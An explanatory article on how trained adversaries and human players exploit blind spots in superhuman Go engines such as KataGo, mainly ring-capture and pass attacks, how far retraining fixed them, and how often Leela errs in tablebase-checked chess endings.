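Ladders, liberties, the columns and Nim also all depend on many moves or points, and getting nearly all of them right can still give the wrong answer. One stone in a distant corner can decide a ladder, and one liberty can decide whether a group lives. Networks work best when similar positions have similar values, which is not the case here. People get these cases right by following a procedure, such as tracing a path or counting, and KataGo's fixes for ladders and liberties run that procedure in ordinary code. A large group that forms a loop is even harder for a network, because judging it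 takes exact counting across much of the board and the shape rarely appears in normal play.

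## How do weak opponents make superhuman Go programs blunder?

Before 2022, nobody is known to have beaten a strong Go engine by making it build a loop of stones and then capturing the loop. The first player to do so regularly was a program that Wang and colleagues trained only to beat KataGo. It usually beats versions of KataGo that are far stronger than any professional, but it plays poorly against people. In a month on the online Go server KGS, it played more than 2,300 games against the public and ranked at about 17 kyu, the level of a novice. Tony Wang, who is also a novice, beat it by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website.

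### Training against a frozen opponent

The attacker in these experiments can query KataGo's network but cannot read its weights, and KataGo does not change during the attack. Anyone who can run a copy of an engine is in this situation.

An attacker with enough computing power could beat KataGo by training a stronger engine, but that wouldn't reveal KataGo's weaknesses. Wang and colleagues therefore tracked how much computation their program, the *adversary*, needed, and checked that it lost to players whom KataGo would beat easily. Because the adversary beats KataGo but loses to novices, it must be exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo.

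The adversary's training resembles self-play, except that its opponent is always the frozen KataGo. It learns only from positions where it is its turn to move, because learning from KataGo's moves would teach it to imitate KataGo. Its network starts out random and loses almost every game at first. It still learns something from these losses because it is also trained on the extra tasks used to train KataGo, such as predicting who will own each point. The network is small, and KataGo's needs nearly 50 times as much computation per position.

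The adversary's search also differs from an ordinary one. On its own turns it uses the usual rule for choosing the next step. On KataGo's turns it draws a move at random from the probabilities in KataGo's policy network. Suppose that a trap gives the adversary a 90% chance of winning if KataGo overlooks it and a 5% chance if KataGo finds the one good reply. If KataGo's network gives that reply a probability of 2%, the trap is worth

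$$0.98 \times 90\% + 0.02 \times 5\% = 88.3\%$$

An ordinary engine would reject the trap because its search assumes the opponent will find the good reply. AlphaGo's futile threats against Lee Sedol may have come from averaging over bad replies that he was never going to play. The adversary also averages over bad replies, but correctly, because it has accurate estimates of how often KataGo's network will play them.

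In this model, KataGo plays directly from its network, without searching. A more accurate version runs a full KataGo search at each of KataGo's turns, but that multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses. Wang and colleagues mostly used the simpler version, even against opponents that searched.

The adversary would have learned little from losing every game, so it trained against progressively stronger opponents. KataGo's developers publish networks from every stage of its training. In the longer of the two main runs, the adversary started against an early, weak network and moved on to a later one each time it won more than half its games. It first played the strongest network without search, then with 2 visits per move, then 4, and so on up to 131,072. Once the network used search, the adversary had to win 75% of its games before moving on.

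### The pass attack

The first weakness this method found concerns the end of the game. The adversary secures one corner, lets KataGo spread over the rest of the board, and leaves a few stones inside KataGo's area. KataGo is far ahead and passes. The adversary passes too, which ends the game. The computer scoring leaves the stray stones on the board, so they cancel most of KataGo's territory. The adversary wins because its corner counts in full.

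This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against KataGo without search, which plays at about the level of a weak professional. Training it took 20.4 days on one standard graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, and its predicted winning margin averaged 134.5 points, but it lost one move later by an average of 86 points.

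Some networks lost to much cruder opponents. One from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, playing without search, lost every game to a program that chose legal moves at random.

Many Go players doubted that this was a real failure, because two people would have removed the stray stones as dead and counted the game as a win for KataGo. A stronger objection was that KataGo had trained under more lenient rules than the ones it lost under. A commenter in the discussion *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional Level Go AIs* explained that its training used a modified version of the computer rules, in which players need not capture dead stones in their own territory.

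Wang and colleagues used that modified version. It removes only stones that could not survive even if the opponent stopped defending. The adversary's stones could have survived in that case, so they stayed on the board. KataGo had trained under the rules it lost under, and its network takes the rules in force as an input. David Wu estimated that this version made up a few percent of its training data, or as much as 10% to 20% counting variants whose small differences should not matter here. The option that makes KataGo pass sooner, as a courtesy to human opponents, was off.

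A little search removes most of this error. With 8 visits per move, KataGo lost 15.3% of its games against this adversary, and with 32 it lost none. This is probably because a search has to look only two plies ahead, at a pass by each side, to reach a finished game with an exact score. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, add that the weakness may have lasted for years because no human player could profit from it under human rules.

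Wang and colleagues then wrote a rule that stops KataGo from passing while it has moves to make outside its own secure territory. The pass adversary lost all 1,000 games against this patched version, which was almost as strong as the original in ordinary play.

### How the ring attack works

A second adversary, trained against the patched KataGo, found a more serious weakness. Its training took 14% as much computation as KataGo's, mostly because of KataGo's long searches in the later stages. For the first half of training, it won by attacking large groups that were short of liberties, often with many kos and loose stones around them. Those attacks failed once KataGo searched a moderate amount. The adversary then settled on attacking *cyclic groups*, which are connected stones that form a closed ring.

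An early, much weaker KataGo network became harder to beat during this period because it played many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do. Some of these moves happened to save the large group, although the network had not detected the threat to it.

Wang and colleagues describe one typical game in detail. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move, and the adversary played White.

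1. White's opening moves were so poor that KataGo put its own chance of winning above 90% before move 10. A strong human would have had a large advantage too.
2. At move 20 White started a small group in one quarter of the board, which any player would normally call dead. Elsewhere White played close to the edge and left the centre to Black. Black's stones gradually surrounded the small group until they connected in a ring.
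3. At move 74 White began to surround the ring from outside with the help of the "dead" stones. This took more than 100 moves, and KataGo often played elsewhere.
4. Until White's move 189, Black could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. A person who had played Go for only a few months might have found it. After move 189 the ring could not escape.

The ring did not have two eyes, and White had stones inside and around it, so its survival depended on its liberties. An amateur would have counted them, and Black had a long time to do so.

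The table gives the adversary's results against the unpatched KataGo, which show that the adversary wasn't exploiting a side effect of the patch. It used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Against the patched version, it won all 1,048 games without search and 95.7% of 1,052 games at 4,096 visits. The fall from 97.3% to 72% is too large to be chance. The difference between the last two rows could be chance, because with 50 games a score of 72% could plausibly reflect a true rate anywhere from 58% to 83%. The ten-million-visit games also spread KataGo's search over 1,024 parallel threads to save time, which makes an engine somewhat weaker than it would be with the same number of visits on one thread.

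### Why doesn't more search help?

KataGo benefits from searching longer, up to a point. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move, all against an earlier version of the adversary, and found the last position in each where it could still have won. With 5,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in two of the ten positions. With 50,000 it did so in five, and with 500,000 in eight.

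The final adversary, which had trained against much longer searches, set deeper traps. In 25 wins against KataGo at 1,600 visits, the earlier version captured the ring an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance. In 25 wins against KataGo at ten million visits, the final version captured it an average of 8.4 moves after. When the researchers gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost with a million, it chose a losing move in all five.

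Eight moves is not far ahead for a search of a billion positions, so the horizon effect can't be the whole explanation. If the value network rates nearly every position with a ring as safe for KataGo, the search is unlikely to concentrate on the few lines that end in capture, and averaging the values of the positions it does examine reproduces the wrong estimate.

The figures in the table understate how often KataGo falls into the trap. The adversary lost 9 of its 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, but in 5 of those losses it had reached a position that it should have won. It let the ring escape, apparently because its search assumed that KataGo would reply without searching ahead. When the researchers gave the adversary a more accurate model of KataGo, it found the winning move in all five positions. In two of them, simulating only 10 visits of KataGo's search was enough.

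### A confident estimate that is wrong

KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a game that it loses this way. The estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring, long after KataGo has missed its last chance to save it. In some games the estimate swings wildly before it settles. In one randomly chosen game, it reversed suddenly several times between moves 248 and 272, during a ko fight. The adversary's estimates for the same games change slowly and are less extreme.

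KataGo's misjudgement is worse for a spectator than AlphaGo's in game four, when AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances was around 70% and fell after eight moves. KataGo's estimate can stay near 100% for a hundred moves while the opponent surrounds the ring. A spectator who trusted it would take KataGo's failure to defend the ring for a slack move by an engine that was winning easily, but a club player who counted the ring's liberties would see the danger.

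### Does KataGo count the same liberties twice?

Wu thinks the network learned a method of counting liberties that works for almost every group except a ring, as he explains in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 blog post about the attack. KataGo's network is *convolutional*, which means each point receives information only from the points next to it at each layer. Information from the far end of a group has to travel from stone to stone over many layers. The simplest way to count is for each stone to add its own liberties to the number it receives from one side and pass the total to the other.

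Consider a row of stones in which each liberty touches only one stone. If stone i has ℓᵢ liberties, and the totals reported from its two sides are Aᵢ and Bᵢ, its estimate for the whole group is

$$\text{count}_i = \ell_i + A_i + B_i$$

Adding the reports from the two sides gives the correct count for a row, since the sides have no stones in common. On a ring, both reports cover the same stones. Take a ring of 20 stones with 6 liberties in all. After 19 steps, a stone that touches none of these liberties has received a report of 6 from each direction and adds them to get 12. If the reports go around again, the count rises to 24. Because of this overcount, a group that is about to lose a capturing race looks completely safe.

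The network could avoid this by keeping track of which stones it has already counted, but that is harder to learn and takes up capacity. Wu estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for another reason occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years. Self-play therefore gave the network almost no reason to learn the more complicated method.

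The blogger doubted that double counting fully explains the errors, because KataGo correctly solves simpler problems where a group has inside liberties. Wu replied that this supports his theory, because KataGo goes wrong only when a large ring is present. In many of the misjudged positions, editing the board to break the ring corrected KataGo's evaluation, even if the inner group stayed surrounded. Wu was more than 70% confident in the general explanation, that a convolutional network had too few examples to learn from.

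KataGo also receives liberty counts from ordinary code, but that input, as Wu described it in 2019, marks only groups with one, two or three liberties. A ring with six is not marked, and by the time it has three the game may be lost. This would help explain why KataGo detects the danger so late.

Wang and colleagues looked for traces of the error inside the network. They prepared pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, with the ring closed in one position and broken in the other. The change did not affect the best move, the liberties or the fate of any group. At layer 26 of the network, two or three of the 256 channels (sets of numbers covering the whole board) responded very differently to the two positions, while earlier layers showed no similar pattern. The same channels stood out in a hand-built position and in positions from real games. They did not react when the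 ring was already broken and the researchers moved a stone that made no difference to it.

This is good evidence that the network treats rings as special, since the control rules out the possibility that it reacts this way to any small change. It is weaker evidence for double counting, because nobody has read a liberty count off these channels and found it too high, and the researchers note that the error may begin in an earlier layer and become most visible at layer 26.

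### Other programs and a human attacker

The adversary, which loses to novices, also beat engines it had never trained against. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, with both engines set to superhuman strength. These rates are low, but the adversary's search still modeled its opponent as KataGo, so it constantly predicted the wrong replies. Even a 3.5% success rate would be respectable for a professional against the world's best player.

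Despite the low rates, other engines also misjudge rings. When Wu manually tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and another independent copy of AlphaZero on ring positions, all of them did as badly as KataGo. He thinks the results differ mostly because the adversary trained specifically against KataGo. Engines also differ in style, and one may happen to play a move that spoils the trap without recognising it.

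People can use the attack more flexibly than the adversary program. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then played without any computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest bot available on KGS. In the remaining game he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move, and won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.

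In the blogger's method, the attacker builds a small group with just enough room to live inside the engine's area, lets the engine surround it, and loosely surrounds that ring of engine stones in turn. The attacker then starts filling the ring's liberties, even if a count suggests that this is too slow, because the engine will usually play elsewhere. To win the game, the captured ring has to be worth more than the engine's lead. He warns that most readers could not do this, because it still takes sound basic skills.

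Other players have since used rings to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, SAI and the Chinese engine Fine Art. The weakness therefore affects a family of engines that all combine convolutional networks with AlphaZero-style training. In 2023, Wu considered it an open question which of the two caused it. He knew of nobody who had tried a different kind of network in Go, and thought such a network might or might not have the same weakness.

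### The attack on an AlphaZero replica

A team at DeepMind led by Finbarr Timbers independently developed a similar attack called *approximate best response*. It also trains a program against a frozen opponent, uses that opponent's own network in the search, and gradually gives the opponent more visits. The team attacked an exact copy of AlphaZero that only DeepMind could run. According to Wang and colleagues, the attack won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when the copy used 800 visits.

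How impressive this is depends on how strong the AlphaZero copy is at 800 visits, and it had never played a person or KataGo. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength by chaining together results between other programs. Chains starting from the old engine GNU Go placed it among the top 300 human players, while those starting from another engine, Pachi, placed it between the top 100 and just below the world number one. A chain through the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol placed it slightly above Lee. The attack on KataGo is the stronger demonstration because it still wins at visit counts where KataGo is clearly superhuman.

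Gleave and colleagues argue that two teams finding distinct exploits in two programs is strong evidence of an intrinsic weakness in the AlphaZero approach. There is good evidence that such programs can be exploited, but I am less sure that the two exploits are distinct. An early version of the DeepMind paper reportedly traced its win to a misjudgement of passes near the end of the game, which sounds like the pass attack. The DeepMind program might also have found the ring attack if someone had first fixed that flaw in its opponent, as Wang and colleagues did.

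### Is KataGo still superhuman?

The blog post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that if a strong amateur can beat the best engine almost every time, engines are not better than people at Go. On this view, it doesn't matter that the idea came from a computer, because chess players also prepare with computers and nobody would say the computer won the game. Pelrine still had to understand the strategy and apply it in new positions without help.

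One critic replied that the title was misleading because the adversary had used up to 14% of KataGo's training computation to find the weakness and could query a perfect copy of its opponent without limit. The critic argued that if someone beat Magnus Carlsen, the best chess player of his generation, after training on millions of queries to a simulation of him, it would not be clear that they deserved the credit. The blogger answered that a weak player still could not beat Carlsen, because only another top grandmaster could exploit the flaws such a search would find.

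The disagreement is partly about what "superhuman" should mean. KataGo reliably beats the best players in ordinary play, but it doesn't reliably beat opponents who know its weaknesses. Wang and colleagues still call it superhuman and use their result to distinguish these two standards. They estimate that KataGo is superhuman from about 128 visits per move. That estimate assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A will beat C, but this assumption fails for their adversary.

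A human champion who lost a ring of stones once would look out for rings in the next game, but a frozen engine repeats the mistake until its developers retrain it. This accounts for much of Pelrine's score, so it seems fair not to treat his 14 wins as a measure of how well he and KataGo understand Go. The weakness still matters to anyone who has to rely on the engine as it is.

### What the attack says about ordinary mistakes

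The weakness rarely makes KataGo lose a normal game. An opponent who isn't trying to make a ring almost never creates one, and even then KataGo loses only if the ring is short of liberties and the opponent notices. This is why the weakness stayed unknown even though professionals and amateurs had played against KataGo and analysed their own games with it since 2019.

A competent amateur who looks at the board can tell that the ring is in danger, so the mistake is visible by the usual test. But for years the relevant positions did not come up, and the mistake went unnoticed. Watching more ordinary games would have revealed the problem very slowly. At Wu's upper limit of one game in 1,000, a person would have to watch about 700 games to have an even chance of seeing a single ring, and that ring might not be in danger.

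The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes a later attack that does not rely on rings. In it, a retrained KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then cannot legally recapture. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but does not work against long searches.

None of this shows how many of KataGo's mistakes are simple, because the method selects for simple ones. A program that plays like a novice can win only if KataGo makes an error so large that a novice could punish it. An adversary like this one would not find any errors that take professional skill or a stronger engine to exploit.

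## Can blind spots be trained away?

DeepMind's experience with AlphaGo suggests that they can. Before the match with Lee Sedol, the team knew that AlphaGo sometimes persistently misjudged a position, a failure they called a *delusion*. In an interview about the project on the Lex Fridman Podcast, David Silver said that a delusion occurred in about one game in five and lasted for tens of moves. Without one, AlphaGo seemed to play far above human level, so he predicted that it would win the match 4–1.

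The team tried many remedies for AlphaGo's delusions. In a 2017 Q&A on Reddit, David Silver said that they finally got rid of the delusions by using less human knowledge and relying more on learning from self-play, though it had been tempting to program in more Go knowledge. He gave his best evidence in *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, published in Communications of the ACM. The team had collected 100 positions that gave rise to delusions, and AlphaZero judged all of them correctly without any special training. When the team repeated the training from new random networks, each run fixed the same delusions in roughly the same order.

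AlphaZero's perfect score is stronger evidence than one from a program that had practised on the 100 positions, because AlphaZero must have learned something more general. But DeepMind does not seem to have published the positions, so outsiders can't test other engines on them. The list also contains only errors that the team had noticed in AlphaGo, so a perfect score is weak evidence about errors that nobody had found yet.

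### What self-play can and cannot correct

Suppose the value network gives Black a 90% chance of winning because it rates a black group as safe, but White can capture the group. Two copies of the engine reach this position in self-play. White's search finds the capture, and White wins. From this game, the value network learns to lower its estimate for positions like this one, and the policy network learns to suggest the capturing move. Silver similarly described a program that expected to win, lost, and so had a chance to correct the gap in its knowledge.

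Self-play corrects an error only when one copy of the network punishes the other's mistake. KataGo's error with rings of stones survived because both copies use the same network and rate the ring as safe, so its owner doesn't defend it and the opponent doesn't attack it. The game ends with the ring still on the board, which seems to confirm the network's estimate. Wu estimates that rings matter in fewer than one game in 1,000, which would mean fewer than 4,200 of the 4.2 million games in KataGo's first main run. Only those in which one copy happened to complete the capture would have helped correct the error.

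In the Reddit session, Thomas Anthony, who had developed a very similar training method, explained why he thought search protects an engine against opponents who leave familiar positions. Such an opponent usually has to play some moves that the search has already learned to answer, so the engine gains an unbeatable lead on the way. KataGo gains a huge lead early in the ring attack, but it can still lose the ring and the game.

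Silver also pointed out that in two-player games, repeated self-improvement is mathematically guaranteed to lead to perfect play if the program can store a separate entry for every position. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions, so a real program has to use a network that treats similar positions alike. Silver accepted that correcting one error can create another. He said on Reddit that there will always be weaknesses, and that training needed the right kind of exploration to avoid getting stuck.

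He predicted that AlphaZero run with much more computing power would beat the old version 100–0, and that the same would happen again a few years later. Even if he is right, such a match would not reveal a weakness that both versions share. If both rate rings as safe, for example, they would rarely attack one.

### Adding rings to KataGo's training

David Wu took a different approach from DeepMind and supplied the missing examples by hand. Since December 2022, some of KataGo's self-play games have started from positions that already contain a ring. The share was 0.08% at first and grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other versions of the trap. KataGo still plays both sides, but neither copy has to build the ring. If the capture is only a few moves away, an ordinary search can find it, and the network learns from the result.

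The method worked quickly against the known attack. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's developer reported that two months of this training had dramatically changed the network's evaluation of many ring positions. By May 2023, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original adversary, even without search.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether KataGo had learned to handle rings in general. The researchers took an adversary that had beaten an earlier version of KataGo and trained it further against the strongest network from December 2023. The original adversary no longer won any games against that network, but the further training raised its win rate to 92%. It won 65% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move and 27% when KataGo used 65,536, so the 92% presumably comes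 from games with less search.

The new adversary still captured rings, but it nearly always built the same shape inside them. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo had learned in training to defend against many other versions of the trap, so fewer versions worked reliably.

**The gift attack.** Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary from an early version of the original one, before it had learned to use rings, and it found a different weakness. KataGo adds a stone to one already in danger, and the adversary captures both by playing a single stone. KataGo could normally capture that stone in return, but this would restore the position from before it gave the stones away. Many rule sets, including the one in these games, have a *superko* rule, which forbids repeating an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo therefore cannot recapture, and a group of the adversary's stones that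 had been dead comes back to life.

The attack won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, which Tseng and colleagues consider enough for superhuman play. A lack of information is an unlikely explanation for the mistake, because KataGo trained under superko rules and receives an input that marks the moves they forbid. The gift would not have helped KataGo even without those rules. Wu found that older networks also misjudged these positions, so the new training probably did not cause the weakness.

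In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its test games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned another adversary against the May 2024 network. It built a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. The fine-tuning took 293 GPU-days, compared with about 41,500 for KataGo's entire training.

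### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's positions covered only the attacks that people had already found. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained both KataGo and an adversary over repeated rounds, starting with the undefended 2022 network and the original adversary. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then fine-tuned the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its strength at ordinary Go.

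Each new KataGo soon beat the adversary it trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it usually kept beating the earlier ones. Its win rate rarely reached 100%, though, even against an adversary that plays ordinary Go badly. The adversary from the ninth round won 59% of its games against the final KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

All nine adversaries attacked rings. They differed mainly in the group inside the ring, which was large in one round, small in others, and sometimes involved kos. Tseng and colleagues say that a person who can beat one version could almost certainly beat them all. An amateur only has to capture the inner group, which has few liberties, before the ring runs out of its own. KataGo improved against each version without learning this general defence.

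They then trained a separate adversary against the final KataGo, again starting from the early version that did not use rings. This adversary had never played any of the intermediate networks, but it also learned to attack a ring. Its trap uses the bamboo joint, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a one-point gap. If the opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, the player can connect on the other. Near the end of the attack, the adversary threatens to cut such a joint and KataGo connects it, as good players normally would. But the connecting stone fills the ring's last spare liberty, so the adversary captures the whole ring on the next move. KataGo could have avoided this by capturing one of the many adversary stones that had only one liberty left.

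This adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Another, trained from the finished ring adversary, won 91% and 5% at the same settings. These drops suggest that nine rounds of training had made KataGo harder to beat when it searches longer, but a failed attack is weak evidence that a network is safe. After rounds five, six and eight, KataGo looked more robust because the adversaries trained against it did poorly. The ninth adversary later beat all of those networks, so the earlier adversaries had probably just got stuck. The original adversary had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a winning strategy.

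The defence also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. The 2022 network beat the defended network trained from it in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues accepted some loss of strength. They also switched off several features of KataGo's normal training to keep the experiment simple, so the defence alone may account for only part of the loss.

### A different kind of network

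Tseng and colleagues also tested Wu's explanation for the ring error, which is that it results from convolutional networks together with a shortage of examples. They trained a *vision transformer* to play Go entirely through self-play. This type of network divides the board into small patches and can compare any two of them directly, so information does not have to travel from stone to stone. The transformer reached roughly the level of the top humans at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals.

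The transformer made the same mistake. A fine-tuned ring adversary won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. The original adversary, which had trained only against convolutional networks, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, close to its 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. The transformer misjudged rings even on an 11×11 board, where information has less distance to cover.

A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these results, had suspected that convolutions caused the blind spot, and conceded that he had apparently been wrong. He still wondered whether the original attack depended on them, since the ring looked different in the transformer's games. KataGo's developer replied that the attack on the transformer was still a ring attack and that the particular variant probably didn't mean much.

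An important limitation of the experiment is that the transformer's training took only 563 GPU-days, about a fortieth of what the 2022 KataGo had received. Training the adversary from scratch would have taken more than four times as long as training the transformer. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much larger transformer might do better. They also mention another team's network that combined convolutions with a transformer. It was more robust than a purely convolutional network, but it still misjudged some ring positions. Convolutions may make the error worse, but it can occur without them.

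### What the defences gained

The table gives the share of games that each adversary won. The last column gives the computing power used to train the adversary, including any earlier versions of it, as a percentage of the power used to train the network it attacked. For the original attack, Tseng and colleagues calculate 10%, a little below the earlier estimate of 14%.

| Network attacked | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Relative training cost |
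|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring | – | 97% | – | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Fine-tuned ring | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth-round ring | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Bamboo joint ring | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
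| Vision transformer | Fine-tuned ring | – | – | 78% | 467% |

Later attacks took more compute to train and were less reliable. The original adversary needed about 2,200 GPU-days of training, the one that beat the May 2024 network about 3,700, and the one from the ninth round about 7,300. At 4,096 visits, none of the new attacks on KataGo matched the original's 97% win rate. But the compute used to train KataGo had also nearly doubled by May 2024, so the attack on that month's network took no more compute relative to KataGo's training than the original did.

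More search also helped the defended networks. Against the ninth-round adversary, for example, 16 times as many visits reduced KataGo's losses from 59% to 42%. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues measured how quickly KataGo improves against a copy of itself when only one side searches longer. It improved more slowly against the strongest adversaries than against its copy, so longer search corrects these errors less efficiently than it corrects ordinary mistakes.

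The defences did not stop the networks from losing in ways that an ordinary player could avoid. Tseng and colleagues found that an amateur who took over at the right moment could stop all of these attacks practically every time. A human expert also carried out several of the attacks against the defended networks.

### Correcting examples or removing the cause

The vision transformer also seemed to have trouble when the professional Ryan Li played the Flying Dagger opening against it, in the variations that KataGo had learned from hand-made positions. *Adversarial policies in Go* explains that the transformer's training did not include those positions. Wu's fix had changed what KataGo knew about that one opening, but self-play without the extra positions could still produce the same error. His ring positions and the ordinary code that reads ladders for KataGo are fixes of the same kind.

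DeepMind's 100 positions are a better test of whether a change removes a cause of errors, because AlphaZero corrected them without seeing the list. The change removed something that had made AlphaGo unreliable in ordinary games, but an independent copy of AlphaZero, given the same kind of training, still misjudged rings. Silver's evidence is therefore compatible with the attacks on KataGo. Self-play can remove errors that repeatedly make one copy lose, but it is much less reliable at removing errors that almost never do.

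*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asked whether KataGo has one or two bugs that more training could fix, or an endless supply of them. The evidence so far suggests something in between. Nearly all the effective attacks involve rings, including two from adversaries that trained against quite different networks, so KataGo may have only a few serious weaknesses. The gift attack shows at least one weakness besides rings. But a fix for a known weakness does not necessarily cover every version of it, and KataGo seems to learn to handle one kind of ring at a time.

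Tseng and colleagues think it might still be possible to train KataGo against so many versions of an attack that no useful one remains, because it needs little computation to learn to beat any single adversary. In the arms race, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defences, so a faster way to find attacks would help. They also suggest training against varied opponents instead of copies, which might provoke errors that self-play never does, or letting KataGo keep learning while someone attacks it. As far as is known, no one has published a test of any of these ideas against ring attacks on a superhuman Go engine. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, told Scientific American in *Can AI Be Superhuman?* that such weaknesses "will be difficult to eliminate".

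KataGo has since adopted transformers. According to its training page, version 1.17.0, released on 29 July 2026, was the first official version to support them, and its developers describe them as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. The first transformer networks joined the public training run on 25 August. They have a better chance of handling rings than the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained, because the run presumably still includes the hand-made positions. Nobody seems to have published a new attack on them yet. Wins against the old adversaries would be weak evidence that they are robust, since earlier KataGo networks learned to beat known adversaries and then lost to new ones.

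## How many engine mistakes does no human notice?

The attacks on KataGo find only errors that a novice could punish. To count smaller errors, researchers need a standard that does not depend on what a person can notice. The strictest standard is an exact solution. Where none exists, game results and contradictory pairs of evaluations prove that some errors occurred.

### Leela in endings with exact answers

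Haque and colleagues examined every legal position in three types of three-piece chess ending and six types of four-piece ending, counting mirror images once. They kept the positions where a mistake was possible, which left about 20.6 million with four pieces. Leela Chess Zero played one move from each, and they used the tablebase to check whether that move changed the outcome. A move that led to a slower win counted as correct, so Leela's odd but harmless endgame play did not add to the number of errors.

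In their fuller account, Haque and colleagues also test a random 1% of the positions with a queen and rook against a queen. The table shows outcome-changing errors per million decisions for a strong network without search and with two amounts of search.

| Ending | Network alone | 400 visits | 1,600 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook v rook | 104 | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn v queen | 1,419 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Queen v queen | 1,496 | 18 | 3 |
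| Pawn v rook | 2,398 | 36 | 5 |
| Queen v rook | 2,539 | 29 | 0.6 |
| Pawn v pawn | 4,412 | 89 | 11 |
| All four-piece endings | 2,306 | 35 | 4 |
| Queen and rook v queen | 18,573 | 857 | 278 |

With three pieces, the network alone made five mistakes in about 54,000 positions, and a search of 400 visits removed all of them.

Only the engines in the columns with search are superhuman. According to *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), an online bot that plays directly from a Leela policy network has reached ratings above 2600 in fast games, clearly below the best humans. Zhou and Riis also give a position where any competent player would notice a forced mate in two moves, but Leela's policy network prefers another move. With search, *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) puts a fairly small Leela network using 1,500 visits at about 3050, well above any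 human.

At roughly that level of search, Leela made 89 mistakes across all the four-piece endings, or one in about 230,000 decisions. In the five-piece ending of queen and rook against queen, it made one in about 3,600, a rate about 65 times as high. Haque and colleagues chose that ending partly because it contains very long wins, so other five-piece endings may be easier. With 1,600 visits, Leela went wrong in 0.105% of the drawn positions but only 0.011% of the won ones.

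The researchers also sorted the positions by *decision depth*. This is the number of plies to checkmate, counted with best play for a won position and after the losing move that holds out longest for a drawn one. Without search, the network erred most at depths that few positions share, even when the depth was small. The researchers suspect that it had seen too few examples, though they measured rarity in the tablebase, not in Leela's training games. With search, the link to rarity disappeared. In queen against rook, the errors that remained after 400 visits all came at high decision depths.

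This suggests that most of the surviving errors would be hard for a person to see, since few players can judge a win that takes 25 moves. But a deep win can be easy to calculate. In one position each side has a king and a pawn, and White wins by moving the pawn two squares. Both pawns then race to promote. White promotes first, gives three checks with the new queen, and captures Black's new queen along the back rank. Leela's network chose the pawn move without any search. With up to 1,600 visits, Leela instead made a king move that only draws, because its value network scored the positions in the race as close to drawn until after both sides had promoted. It switched to the pawn move for good at about 2,700 visits. A strong club player who is used to counting pawn races could probably have found the pawn move.

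Search can also spoil a correct first choice for much longer. In one position with a queen and rook against a queen, White is in check and can win by blocking with the rook. Leela chose this move for the first 36 visits, then switched to king moves that draw, and did not settle on a winning move until about 80,000 visits. More visits initially made the choice worse because the value network misjudged many of the positions after these moves in the same way.

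### Stockfish against the same standard

Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero*, compared the two engines on 17 types of ending with three to five pieces. Without search, Leela's network chose an outcome-changing error in 1.32% of won positions and 1.07% of drawn ones, while Stockfish's network did so in 1.47% and 1.67%. In drawn positions, Stockfish's network erred more often than Leela's with a bishop and knight against a pawn (7.5% to 3.6%), but less often with a queen and rook against a pawn (0.5% to 3.4%).

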